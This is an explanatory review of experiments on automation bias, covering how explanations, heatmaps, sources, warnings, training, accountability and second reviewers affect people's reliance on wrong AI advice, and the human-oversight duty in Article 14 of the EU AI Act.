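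### When is checking cheaper than solving?

In many of these tasks, reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. To check an argument about a reading passage, for example, a person has to read the passage. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that people weigh that effort against what they gain by being right. On this view, someone should check an answer when

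v × (q − p) > c

where v is the value of a right answer, p is the chance of being right after copying the AI, q is the chance of being right after checking, and c is the cost of checking. An explanation changes what people do only if it lowers c enough to tip the balance.

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant whether a 60-page lease allows dogs. The assistant says it does and quotes clause 14. The tenant can check this in half a minute by finding the clause, instead of spending an hour reading the whole lease. The tenant then asks whether anything in the lease lets the landlord raise the rent early, and the assistant says no and gives a paragraph of reasons. However good the reasons sound, the tenant still has to read all 60 pages to check that answer.

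Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this reasoning with mazes in five studies with 731 people in total. Each maze had four possible exits, and an AI suggested one. The AI was wrong on a fifth of the mazes. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, highlighting the route made no clear difference to how often people followed wrong suggestions. In large mazes, 50 squares wide, highlighting reduced overreliance and raised overall accuracy. Tracing a highlighted line through a large maze is much quicker than finding the way out, while a small maze takes little effort either way. When the researchers wrote the route as a list of steps ("left, up, right"), people followed wrong suggestions as often as they did without an explanation.

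The researchers then marked the wrong suggestions as clearly as they could, by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion, but each saw only about three, so the true rate of following them could still be a few percent.

In the fourth study, people followed fewer wrong suggestions when each right answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. If copying the AI is right 80% of the time and careful checking is nearly always right, checking earns an average of about 10 cents more per answer at the higher rate and 0.2 cents more at the lower one. Participants normally earned $4 for 20 minutes, and at that wage 10 cents pays for 30 seconds of checking and 0.2 cents for less than one second. In the last study, people put a higher price on explanations that were easier to read and on explanations for harder mazes.

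In medium mazes, people who saw highlighted routes did better than those who saw written ones, but the comparison with no explanation was too uncertain to show a benefit. The point at which explanations begin to help is therefore only roughly known, even for mazes.

Mazes are also unusually favourable to explanations. A wrong route always crossed a wall, so anyone who traced it would find the mistake. A language model's argument can start from a false fact and have no visible gap in its reasoning. Vasconcelos and colleagues also treat overreliance as a choice, much as Lyell and Coiera's idea of verification complexity links it to the work of checking. This account leaves out people like Manzey's participants, who opened the right readings but did not register what they showed.

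### Heatmaps on mammograms

Radiologists don't get explanations that make an AI system's errors as obvious as a route drawn through a wall. The usual explanation for a system's reading of a mammogram is a heatmap, which colours the areas that most influenced the output. Radiologists can use it to spot when the system relied on the wrong area, but not when it misinterpreted the right area.

In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), 92 radiologists rated both breasts in 15 mammography examinations. The AI's suggested category was wrong for 8 of the 30 breasts, usually by one step on the BI-RADS scale. Some radiologists could see only the suggestion, some could also open a heatmap, and others could open a heatmap and a list of features that had supposedly influenced the AI. Radiologists in every group followed both right and wrong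 suggestions, and the explanations had little effect.

In a companion experiment, the researchers first tried to change radiologists' attitudes with videos about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses or both. This also had little effect. With 92 radiologists divided among many conditions, a moderate benefit could have gone unnoticed. Any benefit from the heatmaps was also likely to be small, because a senior radiologist had drawn them around the area most likely to be diseased, so a heatmap could mark the right spot even when the category beside it was wrong.

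Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues got a more encouraging result in *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* (European Radiology, 2026). According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, first without AI, then with an AI system's suggested categories, and finally with the categories and heatmaps. The readings were at least a month apart. The researchers had secretly moved 30% of the categories by one step. Radiologists saw half of the altered categories before making their own decision and the other half afterwards.

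| Response to an altered category | Category only | Category and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it when it came first | 36.1% (65 of 180) | 17.8% (32 of 180) |
| Gave up a right first answer for it | 33.9% (61 of 180) | 17.2% (31 of 180) |

Heatmaps appear to have halved the influence of wrong categories. After statistical adjustment, the odds of following a wrong category that came first fell by 44%, equivalent to a smaller fall in probability, from 36% to about 24%. The least experienced radiologists improved the most, but there were only two of them.

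The heatmaps are not the only possible cause, because they always came in the third session, after the radiologists had read every mammogram twice and seen dozens of doubtful suggestions. No group read the mammograms a third time with categories alone. The altered categories may also have been easier to catch than real mistakes. If the heatmaps still reflected the software's original finding, some would have conflicted with the false category beside them, whereas a real mistake and its heatmap come from the same calculation.

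Heatmaps are not very accurate either. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of explanation methods, none of which had tested the methods on people reading mammograms. In one comparison of three common methods, the hottest point of the heatmap fell on the lesion in only 30% to 41% of cases. The best of the three, Grad-CAM, produced the heatmaps in the experiment with six radiologists. If those heatmaps were no more accurate, some of the improvement probably came from rereading or general caution.

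*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports an experiment with other kinds of X-ray in which participants generally became less accurate after seeing a heatmap. Their accuracy recovered when they saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence.

### Written explanations from language models

A language model can produce a fluent explanation for almost any answer, including a wrong one. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones. People also took inconsistencies within an answer as a sign that it was unreliable.

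Explanations save time. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes a study by Si and colleagues (2024) in which people checked factual claims. People who used ChatGPT were faster than those who read Wikipedia passages and about as accurate overall, but ChatGPT's explanations made them less accurate when the explanations were wrong. An explanation that replaces the evidence makes a decision easier to reach, but not necessarily easier to check.

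Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested written explanations of a model's forecasts of household electricity use. Two language models played non-expert readers and judged the forecasts with different amounts of information. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks. When estimating how far off a forecast was, the simulated readers were right 41.7% of the time with the data alone and 39.2% with the data and an explanation.

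The researchers also report that explanations raised the simulated readers' confidence, and that the presence of text mattered more than its content. When the forecasting model received abnormal inputs, explanations made the readers less likely to flag its forecasts as unreliable. But the simulated readers were two language models, which may react to text differently from people and had also written the explanations they were judging. The results justify testing such explanations on people, but they are not evidence of how people respond.

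A question may work better than an explanation because it gives the reader less to agree with. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which people were better at telling true claims from false ones when a system phrased its assessment as a question than when it explained its reasoning or gave no feedback.

### Do people open the sources?

Sources can provide evidence from outside the model, but only to someone who looks at them. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three of them incorrectly. Participants could use any other website or AI tool, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Many still relied on wrong answers, and others distrusted correct ones.

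Whether people checked an answer depended mostly on the person. Some checked regardless of the answer, and others trusted the chatbot by default. Prior trust in chatbots mattered more than any feature of the answer. This does not fit well with the cost-benefit account, under which people should check more when an answer is doubtful or easy to look up. However, participants earned 10 pence for each question they answered, which gave them little reason to check, and they may not have been able to tell which answers were doubtful.

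People who consulted another AI tool were more accurate, but people who searched the web were not. This doesn't show that a second chatbot is a better check in general, because the researchers had chosen which of their chatbot's answers would be wrong, and another assistant was not especially likely to repeat those mistakes. With an ordinary error, two assistants trained on similar text might give the same wrong answer. Some of the questions were also hard to look up. For example, the answer to which country has the most forest per person changed from Suriname to Guyana after the experiment.

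Searching online can strengthen a false belief. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024) in which people who searched to evaluate false or misleading news became 18% to 22% more likely to rate it as true. People with weaker digital skills were especially likely to find unreliable pages.

People can open the right source and still make the wrong decision. When physicians who used CORA changed a right answer to a wrong one, they usually believed that a cited passage supported the new answer. A citation can also reassure people who never open it, because its presence suggests that somebody could check the claim. Other displays can have a similar effect. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, scores for reasoning steps led people to open fewer links.

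### A friendly chatbot and a button to check it

Conversational style affects how much people believe an answer, though it is no evidence that the answer is correct. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared set and received false information, in a style that was more conversational for some people than for others. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

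People found false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the conversational style making people less likely to think of machines as mechanical and incapable of subjective judgement, an assumption they call the negative machine heuristic. Yazan and colleagues found a related effect: when a chatbot was wrong, participants agreed with it more often if it was warm than if it was neutral.

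The health assistant also came in four versions with different checking tools (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). One had no tool, and another displayed a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A third had a button that people could click to see whether evidence supported the answer, and the fourth required them to click it to continue. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. When clicking was optional, nearly half did so.

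When the button was optional, the people who clicked it may already have been more sceptical, so the version with the compulsory button provides better evidence that checking itself lowers trust. The experiment measured how credible people found the information, not what they would do about their health. The assistant's information was always false, so a tool that made people doubt everything would have looked just as successful. A fair test would include true answers and count how many people rejected them after checking.

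In Liao and Sundar's study, checking took one click, but about half of the people who could choose whether to check still didn't. Most of them probably saw no reason to, or were content to finish a task in which a wrong belief had no consequences for them. A compulsory check avoids that problem, but in everyday use it would often interrupt people when the answer was correct, and they might learn to click without reading the result.

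### Matching each claim to its evidence

An ordinary citation often leads to a whole article, and the reader has to find the relevant passage. PaperTrail, the tool that Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested, uses a language model to extract individual claims and evidence from both a set of scientific papers and an assistant's answer, then matches the two. The reader can see which statements in the answer have no support in the papers and which claims in the papers the answer leaves out. Showing the omitted claims is unusual because it addresses omission errors, which citations cannot reveal.

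PaperTrail made its users more cautious, but they did not edit more. One possible reason is that they had limited time. Another is that they found the detailed breakdown cluttered the screen, although they liked having it. Making claims easier to check may also not have been enough, because users still had to rewrite a passage after finding an unsupported claim in it.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues calculated how many characters people changed, which is also a crude measure of reliance. Correcting a wrong number may take two keystrokes, while polishing a correct paragraph may take hundreds. The result shows that people kept most of the model's text, but not how many of its errors they kept.

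People can also show automation bias toward a checking tool. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a study of live fact-checking in which the system generally helped people tell true statements from false ones, but its mistakes led them away from accurate information. If PaperTrail wrongly matches a claim to a passage, the reader may not check that claim.

### What makes an answer cheaper to check?

The form of a source can matter more than the number of sources. Suppose an assistant's answer makes twelve claims and the user could write a similar answer in half an hour. If each claim links to a long document and finding the relevant passage takes two minutes, checking every claim takes 24 minutes, so using the assistant saves little time. If the passage appears beside each claim and takes ten seconds to read, checking them all takes two minutes. Most people would plausibly check the claims in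 the second case but not in the first, although no experiment has compared the two directly.

A passage quoted as evidence has to come from the source document. If the language model generates the quotation instead of copying it, it can fabricate the quotation as well as the claim, and the user has to open the source anyway. Ordinary software can avoid this by copying the text from the file. The surrounding sentences should be visible too, since a passage can seem to support a claim only because the assistant left out the next sentence.

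A written explanation makes an answer easier to check when it shows steps that the user can test separately. A calculation with its inputs does this, as does code with a test that the user understands and can run. A paragraph on why a diagnosis fits the symptoms usually does not, because a wrong diagnosis can also fit most of them. The doctor would need to know which findings count against the diagnosis, or which other diagnosis would explain the symptoms better.

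Even perfect sources do little to reveal some omissions. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, one draft reply attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach virus when the child had a diabetic emergency. A link to the message describing those symptoms would have been accurate, but a physician who opened it would have found symptoms that fitted a stomach virus and nothing to suggest diabetes.

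## Do warnings, training, accountability or a second person help?

Warnings, training, accountability and a second person are meant to change how people treat a tool's output without changing the tool. They are attractive partly because some of them, like a line of text under a chatbot's answer, cost almost nothing. In her report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment that tested warnings, training and a second person together.

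The team had 144 students do the simulated flying task from the earlier experiment, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs. Everyone had the automated aid, which failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. In each pair, a "pilot" did the tracking and pressed all the buttons, while a "co-pilot" helped watch the instruments and worked through a set of multiplication problems. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" with every directive. The team also gave three kinds of training:

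| Training | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Students could check directives against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| Students had to check every directive | 3.31 |
| Students had to check, and learned about omission and commission errors | 2.59 |

Students taught about the two kinds of error followed a third fewer wrong directives than students given the basic training, but they still followed 43%. Neither the word "Verify" nor the second person made a significant difference to either kind of error. None of these measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

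Skitka concludes that explaining the errors helped and that ordering people to check did not. The published figures support only part of this. With 32 individuals or pairs per group, the gap between 3.31 and 2.59 is small enough to be due to chance, although Skitka reports it as significant. The reported F value of 12.80 for the main test also looks wrong, since the means and standard deviations imply about 3.8. The group with the fullest training still clearly did better than the group with basic training, but it had also been ordered to check, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the order from that of the explanation.

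It makes sense that "Verify" did not reduce omission errors, because the word appeared only with a directive, and omission errors happen when there is no directive. The students who learned about omission errors knew that the aid could fail to alert them, but to act on that they had to watch every gauge throughout the flight, which is much harder than checking one gauge when a message appears.

### Notices that a chatbot can make mistakes

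The standing notice on a chatbot resembles Skitka's prompt. It appears with both right and wrong answers, so it doesn't help people decide which ones to check, and they soon get used to it.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested this warning on 186 medical students. The students chose between two diagnoses for each of three cases, then read advice attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other diagnosis. They switched 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% of the time with it prominently displayed.

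Despite its title, the trial can't establish whether the notice helps people reject wrong advice. The researchers had written every case to fit both diagnoses, so switching was not a mistake. Students also rarely switched, which left the notice little to prevent, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that the notice halved or doubled the odds of switching. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those with the notice explained why they disagreed with the advice, compared with 51% of those without it. The notice may have made some students think a little more, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

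A test with right and wrong answers gave a more favourable result. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was equally likely to be good or bad, and answered again. One group saw a disclaimer under the advice that reminded them to verify it and adapt it to their problem. Another saw uncertain words highlighted. A third got reasoning that implied an answer without stating it.

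The table covers the logic questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

| Form of advice | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| With the answer implied | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting and implied answers led people to reject more wrong advice, but these groups also seemed to follow less right advice. Only the disclaimer appeared to improve both. Bo and colleagues divided the rate at which people followed right advice by the rate at which they followed wrong advice, and the disclaimer raised that ratio from about 1.2 to 1.6.

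This is weak evidence for disclaimers. None of the interventions significantly improved the ratio on the bean-counting task. Bo and colleagues compared the ratio with that under plain advice twelve times, counting the three thresholds they used for that task, so one result with a p-value of 0.04 could easily occur by chance. Final accuracy on the logic questions did not differ significantly between the groups either. Participants also saw the disclaimer only four times, and the researchers expect that people would learn to ignore it over a longer period.

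A warning's timing and content probably matter more than whether there is one. In the trip-planning experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people followed a chatbot's steering less often when a warning about the specific advice appeared as the steering happened. Such a warning requires software that can detect the problem, and for most factual mistakes that software would amount to a better assistant.

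### Telling people to ignore the software

Three laboratory experiments with computer-aided detection tested how strong a warning has to be. In each, about 40 people with no medical training learned to recognise a few examples of masses and then searched mammograms for them. Red boxes marked some masses but not others, and sometimes marked healthy tissue. Half of the participants read a message about the software's benefits, and the other half read one about its drawbacks.

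In the first experiment, the negative message said the boxes were likely to make people miss a cancer if used incorrectly, and it had no detectable effect. In the second, the message said the boxes were often wrong and told people, partly in capital letters, to ignore them. When a box was in the wrong place, these participants missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms than those who had been encouraged to use the boxes. When a box was right, they missed no more cancers than the others, perhaps because a red box attracts the eye even when people intend to ignore it.

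The third experiment repeated the strong messages with cancer in 10% of the images instead of 50%. The negative message again reduced false alarms, but it no longer reduced missed cancers. This version is closer to real screening, where cancer is even rarer.

None of the experiments included a group with a neutral message, so some of the difference may come from the positive message, which said the boxes had accurately predicted where cancers were and asked people to use them. Telling people to ignore a tool is also an odd safeguard, because a hospital that wanted its staff to ignore an assistant would have no reason to buy it. The advice was reasonable in the third experiment, though, where only 60 of the 305 boxes marked a cancer.

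### General lessons about AI

A course in AI literacy usually covers how language models work, where they fail and how to use them. The simplest version is a short text, which Puppart and Aru (2025) tested in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They gave the text to 19 Estonian school students in their final year, while 17 others read only a general introduction. All of them then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations. Four of the recommendations were wrong.

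| | General introduction | AI literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong recommendations | 56% | 49% |
| Rejected right recommendations | 19% | 37% |

The seven-point drop in overreliance could easily be due to chance, while the rise in underreliance was statistically significant. With so few students, the true effect on overreliance could be anything from a reduction of more than 25 points to an increase of more than 10. The design probably exaggerated the harm from the text. Students had to accept or reject each recommendation before choosing their own answer, and rejecting it removed ChatGPT's answer from the options. A student who rejected a right answer only to check it by working out the puzzle could no longer give that answer.

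The experiment also shows that scepticism is of little use without skill. Students in the two groups rejected wrong recommendations 69 times, but then chose the right answer in only 22 of those cases.

Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce overreliance. One text was a warning that an AI system became less accurate on unfamiliar data. People can learn from such a warning when to be careful, but not from a general account of language models. Longer general training does not always prevent overreliance either. In a trial by Qazi and colleagues, summarised in NEJM Clinician, physicians had completed 20 hours of such training and still did worse when given flawed advice.

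Experience with chatbots is not a substitute for training. Yazan and colleagues found that people more familiar with chatbots were less accurate when the study's chatbot was wrong. By contrast, Puppart and Aru cite a study by Jacobs and colleagues (2021) in which clinicians with no knowledge of machine learning were seven times more likely than very knowledgeable ones to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation. Using a tool often and knowing how it works may have opposite effects, though both findings are correlations.

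### Practice with the tool's answers

Practice teaches people what they can do when an answer looks doubtful. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop for French students aged 13 to 15. Working in small groups, the students predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

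The 76 students who had attended the workshop accepted 52% of the poor prompts, compared with 67% for the 40 students who had not. After using a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They accepted good prompts almost as often as the others (74% against 79%), so the workshop did not simply make them suspicious. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and scored slightly higher on the problems.

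This is the most promising result for training with generative assistants, but timetables determined which whole classes took part, and the classes may have differed beforehand. Another 27 students attended the workshop but were absent for the test. Most of the chatbot's failures were vague or incomplete answers to vague questions, and a follow-up question can fix those. Clerc and colleagues did not test whether students would catch a confident, specific falsehood by looking it up elsewhere.

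The students' answers to questionnaires about AI and their own thinking did not reliably predict what they did. This matters because organisations often judge training by such questionnaires. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, observe that the evidence for educators' AI training comes largely from self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews, which reveal little about whether educators apply what they learn.

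A more targeted approach is to teach people where a particular model fails. A nurse who knows that an assistant often confuses two similar drug names can check those names and spend less time on the rest. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) examined why earlier attempts at this had not fully succeeded. To test whether a model's errors form patterns worth teaching, they sorted the questions in two datasets by labels such as topic, and found sizable groups on which a language model was especially error-prone. Automatic methods for discovering such patterns still need to improve before anyone can teach them reliably. The researchers also propose testing whether people can use a pattern to anticipate errors, which measures learning more directly than a change in overall accuracy does.

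Even a good list of failures would go out of date when the developer changed the model. Some mistakes also follow no pattern, as the scattered failures in *Humanity's First Exam* suggest.

People can instead learn by experiencing failures themselves. Early mistakes made people more careful in the life-support simulator but not in the emissions task, where many may not have noticed them. Practice with failures should therefore show people each mistake after they have had a chance to catch it.

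Feedback after every case does this, but there is little evidence on how well it works by itself with generative assistants. Shaw and Nave combined feedback with payment in their puzzle experiment. In the drug experiments by Vinas and colleagues, physicians learned whether each patient had recovered, but not whether the AI system's label had been right. For training, a hospital could use old cases with known outcomes to show doctors which of an assistant's claims were wrong.

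### What are people accountable for?

Accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's decisions to somebody, could reduce automation bias by giving people a reason to check. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, reported less bias among people who saw themselves as accountable, but this was a correlation. In the later cockpit experiment by Mosier and colleagues, pilots who felt accountable again made fewer errors, but imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect.

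In a study from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The effect of accountability therefore seems to depend on what people are accountable for. A clerk who is accountable only for the number of files processed has a reason to accept an assistant's output quickly. Making the clerk accountable for mistakes adds a reason to check it.

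The pilots may have responded less than the students because they already felt responsible for the aircraft. Students in a laboratory have no such responsibility until a researcher gives it to them. If that explanation is right, extra accountability would do little for doctors and lawyers, who can already lose their licences, and more for people whose routine work nobody reviews.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task. Those whose aid was 60% reliable made more errors than those whose aid was 80% reliable, but the difference disappeared among students who were accountable. Accountability seems to have prevented the extra errors associated with the less reliable aid, but the result is rough because the small sample was divided between two levels of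 reliability and two of accountability.

Paying people for accuracy also gives them a reason to check, but it had limited effects in the experiments by Shaw and Nave and by Marcoccia and colleagues. Paid participants still did much worse with wrong advice than with no advice. Motivation cannot help someone who has forgotten the film or can't solve the puzzle.

Accountability can also make people more likely to follow the tool. If a doctor expects heavy criticism for ignoring a correct alert but little for following a wrong one, the doctor is safest following every alert, even when that isn't best for the patient. Reviewers would avoid creating this incentive by checking what evidence the doctor looked at, whether or not the doctor agreed with the tool.

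### When is a second person a second check?

On average, participants in Skitka's experiment missed 31% of the events that the aid failed to announce. If two people each missed 31% independently, and either could alert the other, the pair would miss about 10%. The pairs did not do significantly better than individuals, so the students in each pair were not acting as independent checks.

One reason may be that the co-pilot was busy with multiplication. Another may be that both students had the same aid, and so the same reason to relax. Skitka also cites research on "social loafing", the tendency to make less effort in a group. In one study, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting flashes on a screen as people working alone. A parallel simulator study found that two-person crews of pilots also made errors of omission and commission, but it had no pilots flying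 alone for comparison.

Research has found that double reading of mammograms, as in British breast screening, increases the number of cancers detected. Unlike Skitka's co-pilots, the second reader has to decide on every case.

Some of that benefit may disappear if both readers see the same AI output. In the experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, pairs of radiologists discussed the cases that either had flagged, yet they found fewer cancers with AI than without it. If both readers are reassured because the AI marked nothing, neither flags the case, so they never discuss it.

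The same applies to documents. A manager who approves an AI-written report after an employee has edited it reads the same fluent text as the employee and may also assume the employee has checked the facts. The manager's review would be more useful if they first read the source material, or checked a few important claims against it without knowing which ones the employee had checked, though either takes longer than just signing the report.

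### The legal duty to keep people aware

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias as part of its requirement for human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the text, providers must supply these systems in a way that helps overseers remember that they may follow the output automatically or trust it too much. Beyond this awareness, the same paragraph requires that overseers be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and interpret its output correctly.

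The duty does not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the amendment did not change the oversight obligations for Annex III systems. Everyday use of a chatbot to draft an email falls outside these rules.

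The experiments suggest that awareness of automation bias is not enough to prevent it. Skitka's best-informed students knew about both kinds of error and had orders to check and accurate gauges in front of them, but they still followed more than two in five wrong directives and missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. Warning notices have had little effect in the few trials with language models, and a provider could easily add one and consider the duty met.

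*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, notes that the Act places the awareness duty on providers, although some causes of the bias lie in the system's design and the context where people use it. A provider can write a training manual, but the employer decides how much time a caseworker has for each file. The duty is also hard to enforce because an inspector can't observe awareness. An inspector could measure how often staff overrule the system in test cases where it is wrong, but the duty doesn't cover performance.

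Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users' understanding of AI systems. A qualification based on such test cases would measure automation bias more directly than a written exam, since people can describe the bias correctly and still show it.

Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces on camera footage. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately verified it. This is closer to double reading than to Skitka's pairs. But both people will normally start from the same suggested match, and if each expects the system to be right, they can both confirm the wrong face.
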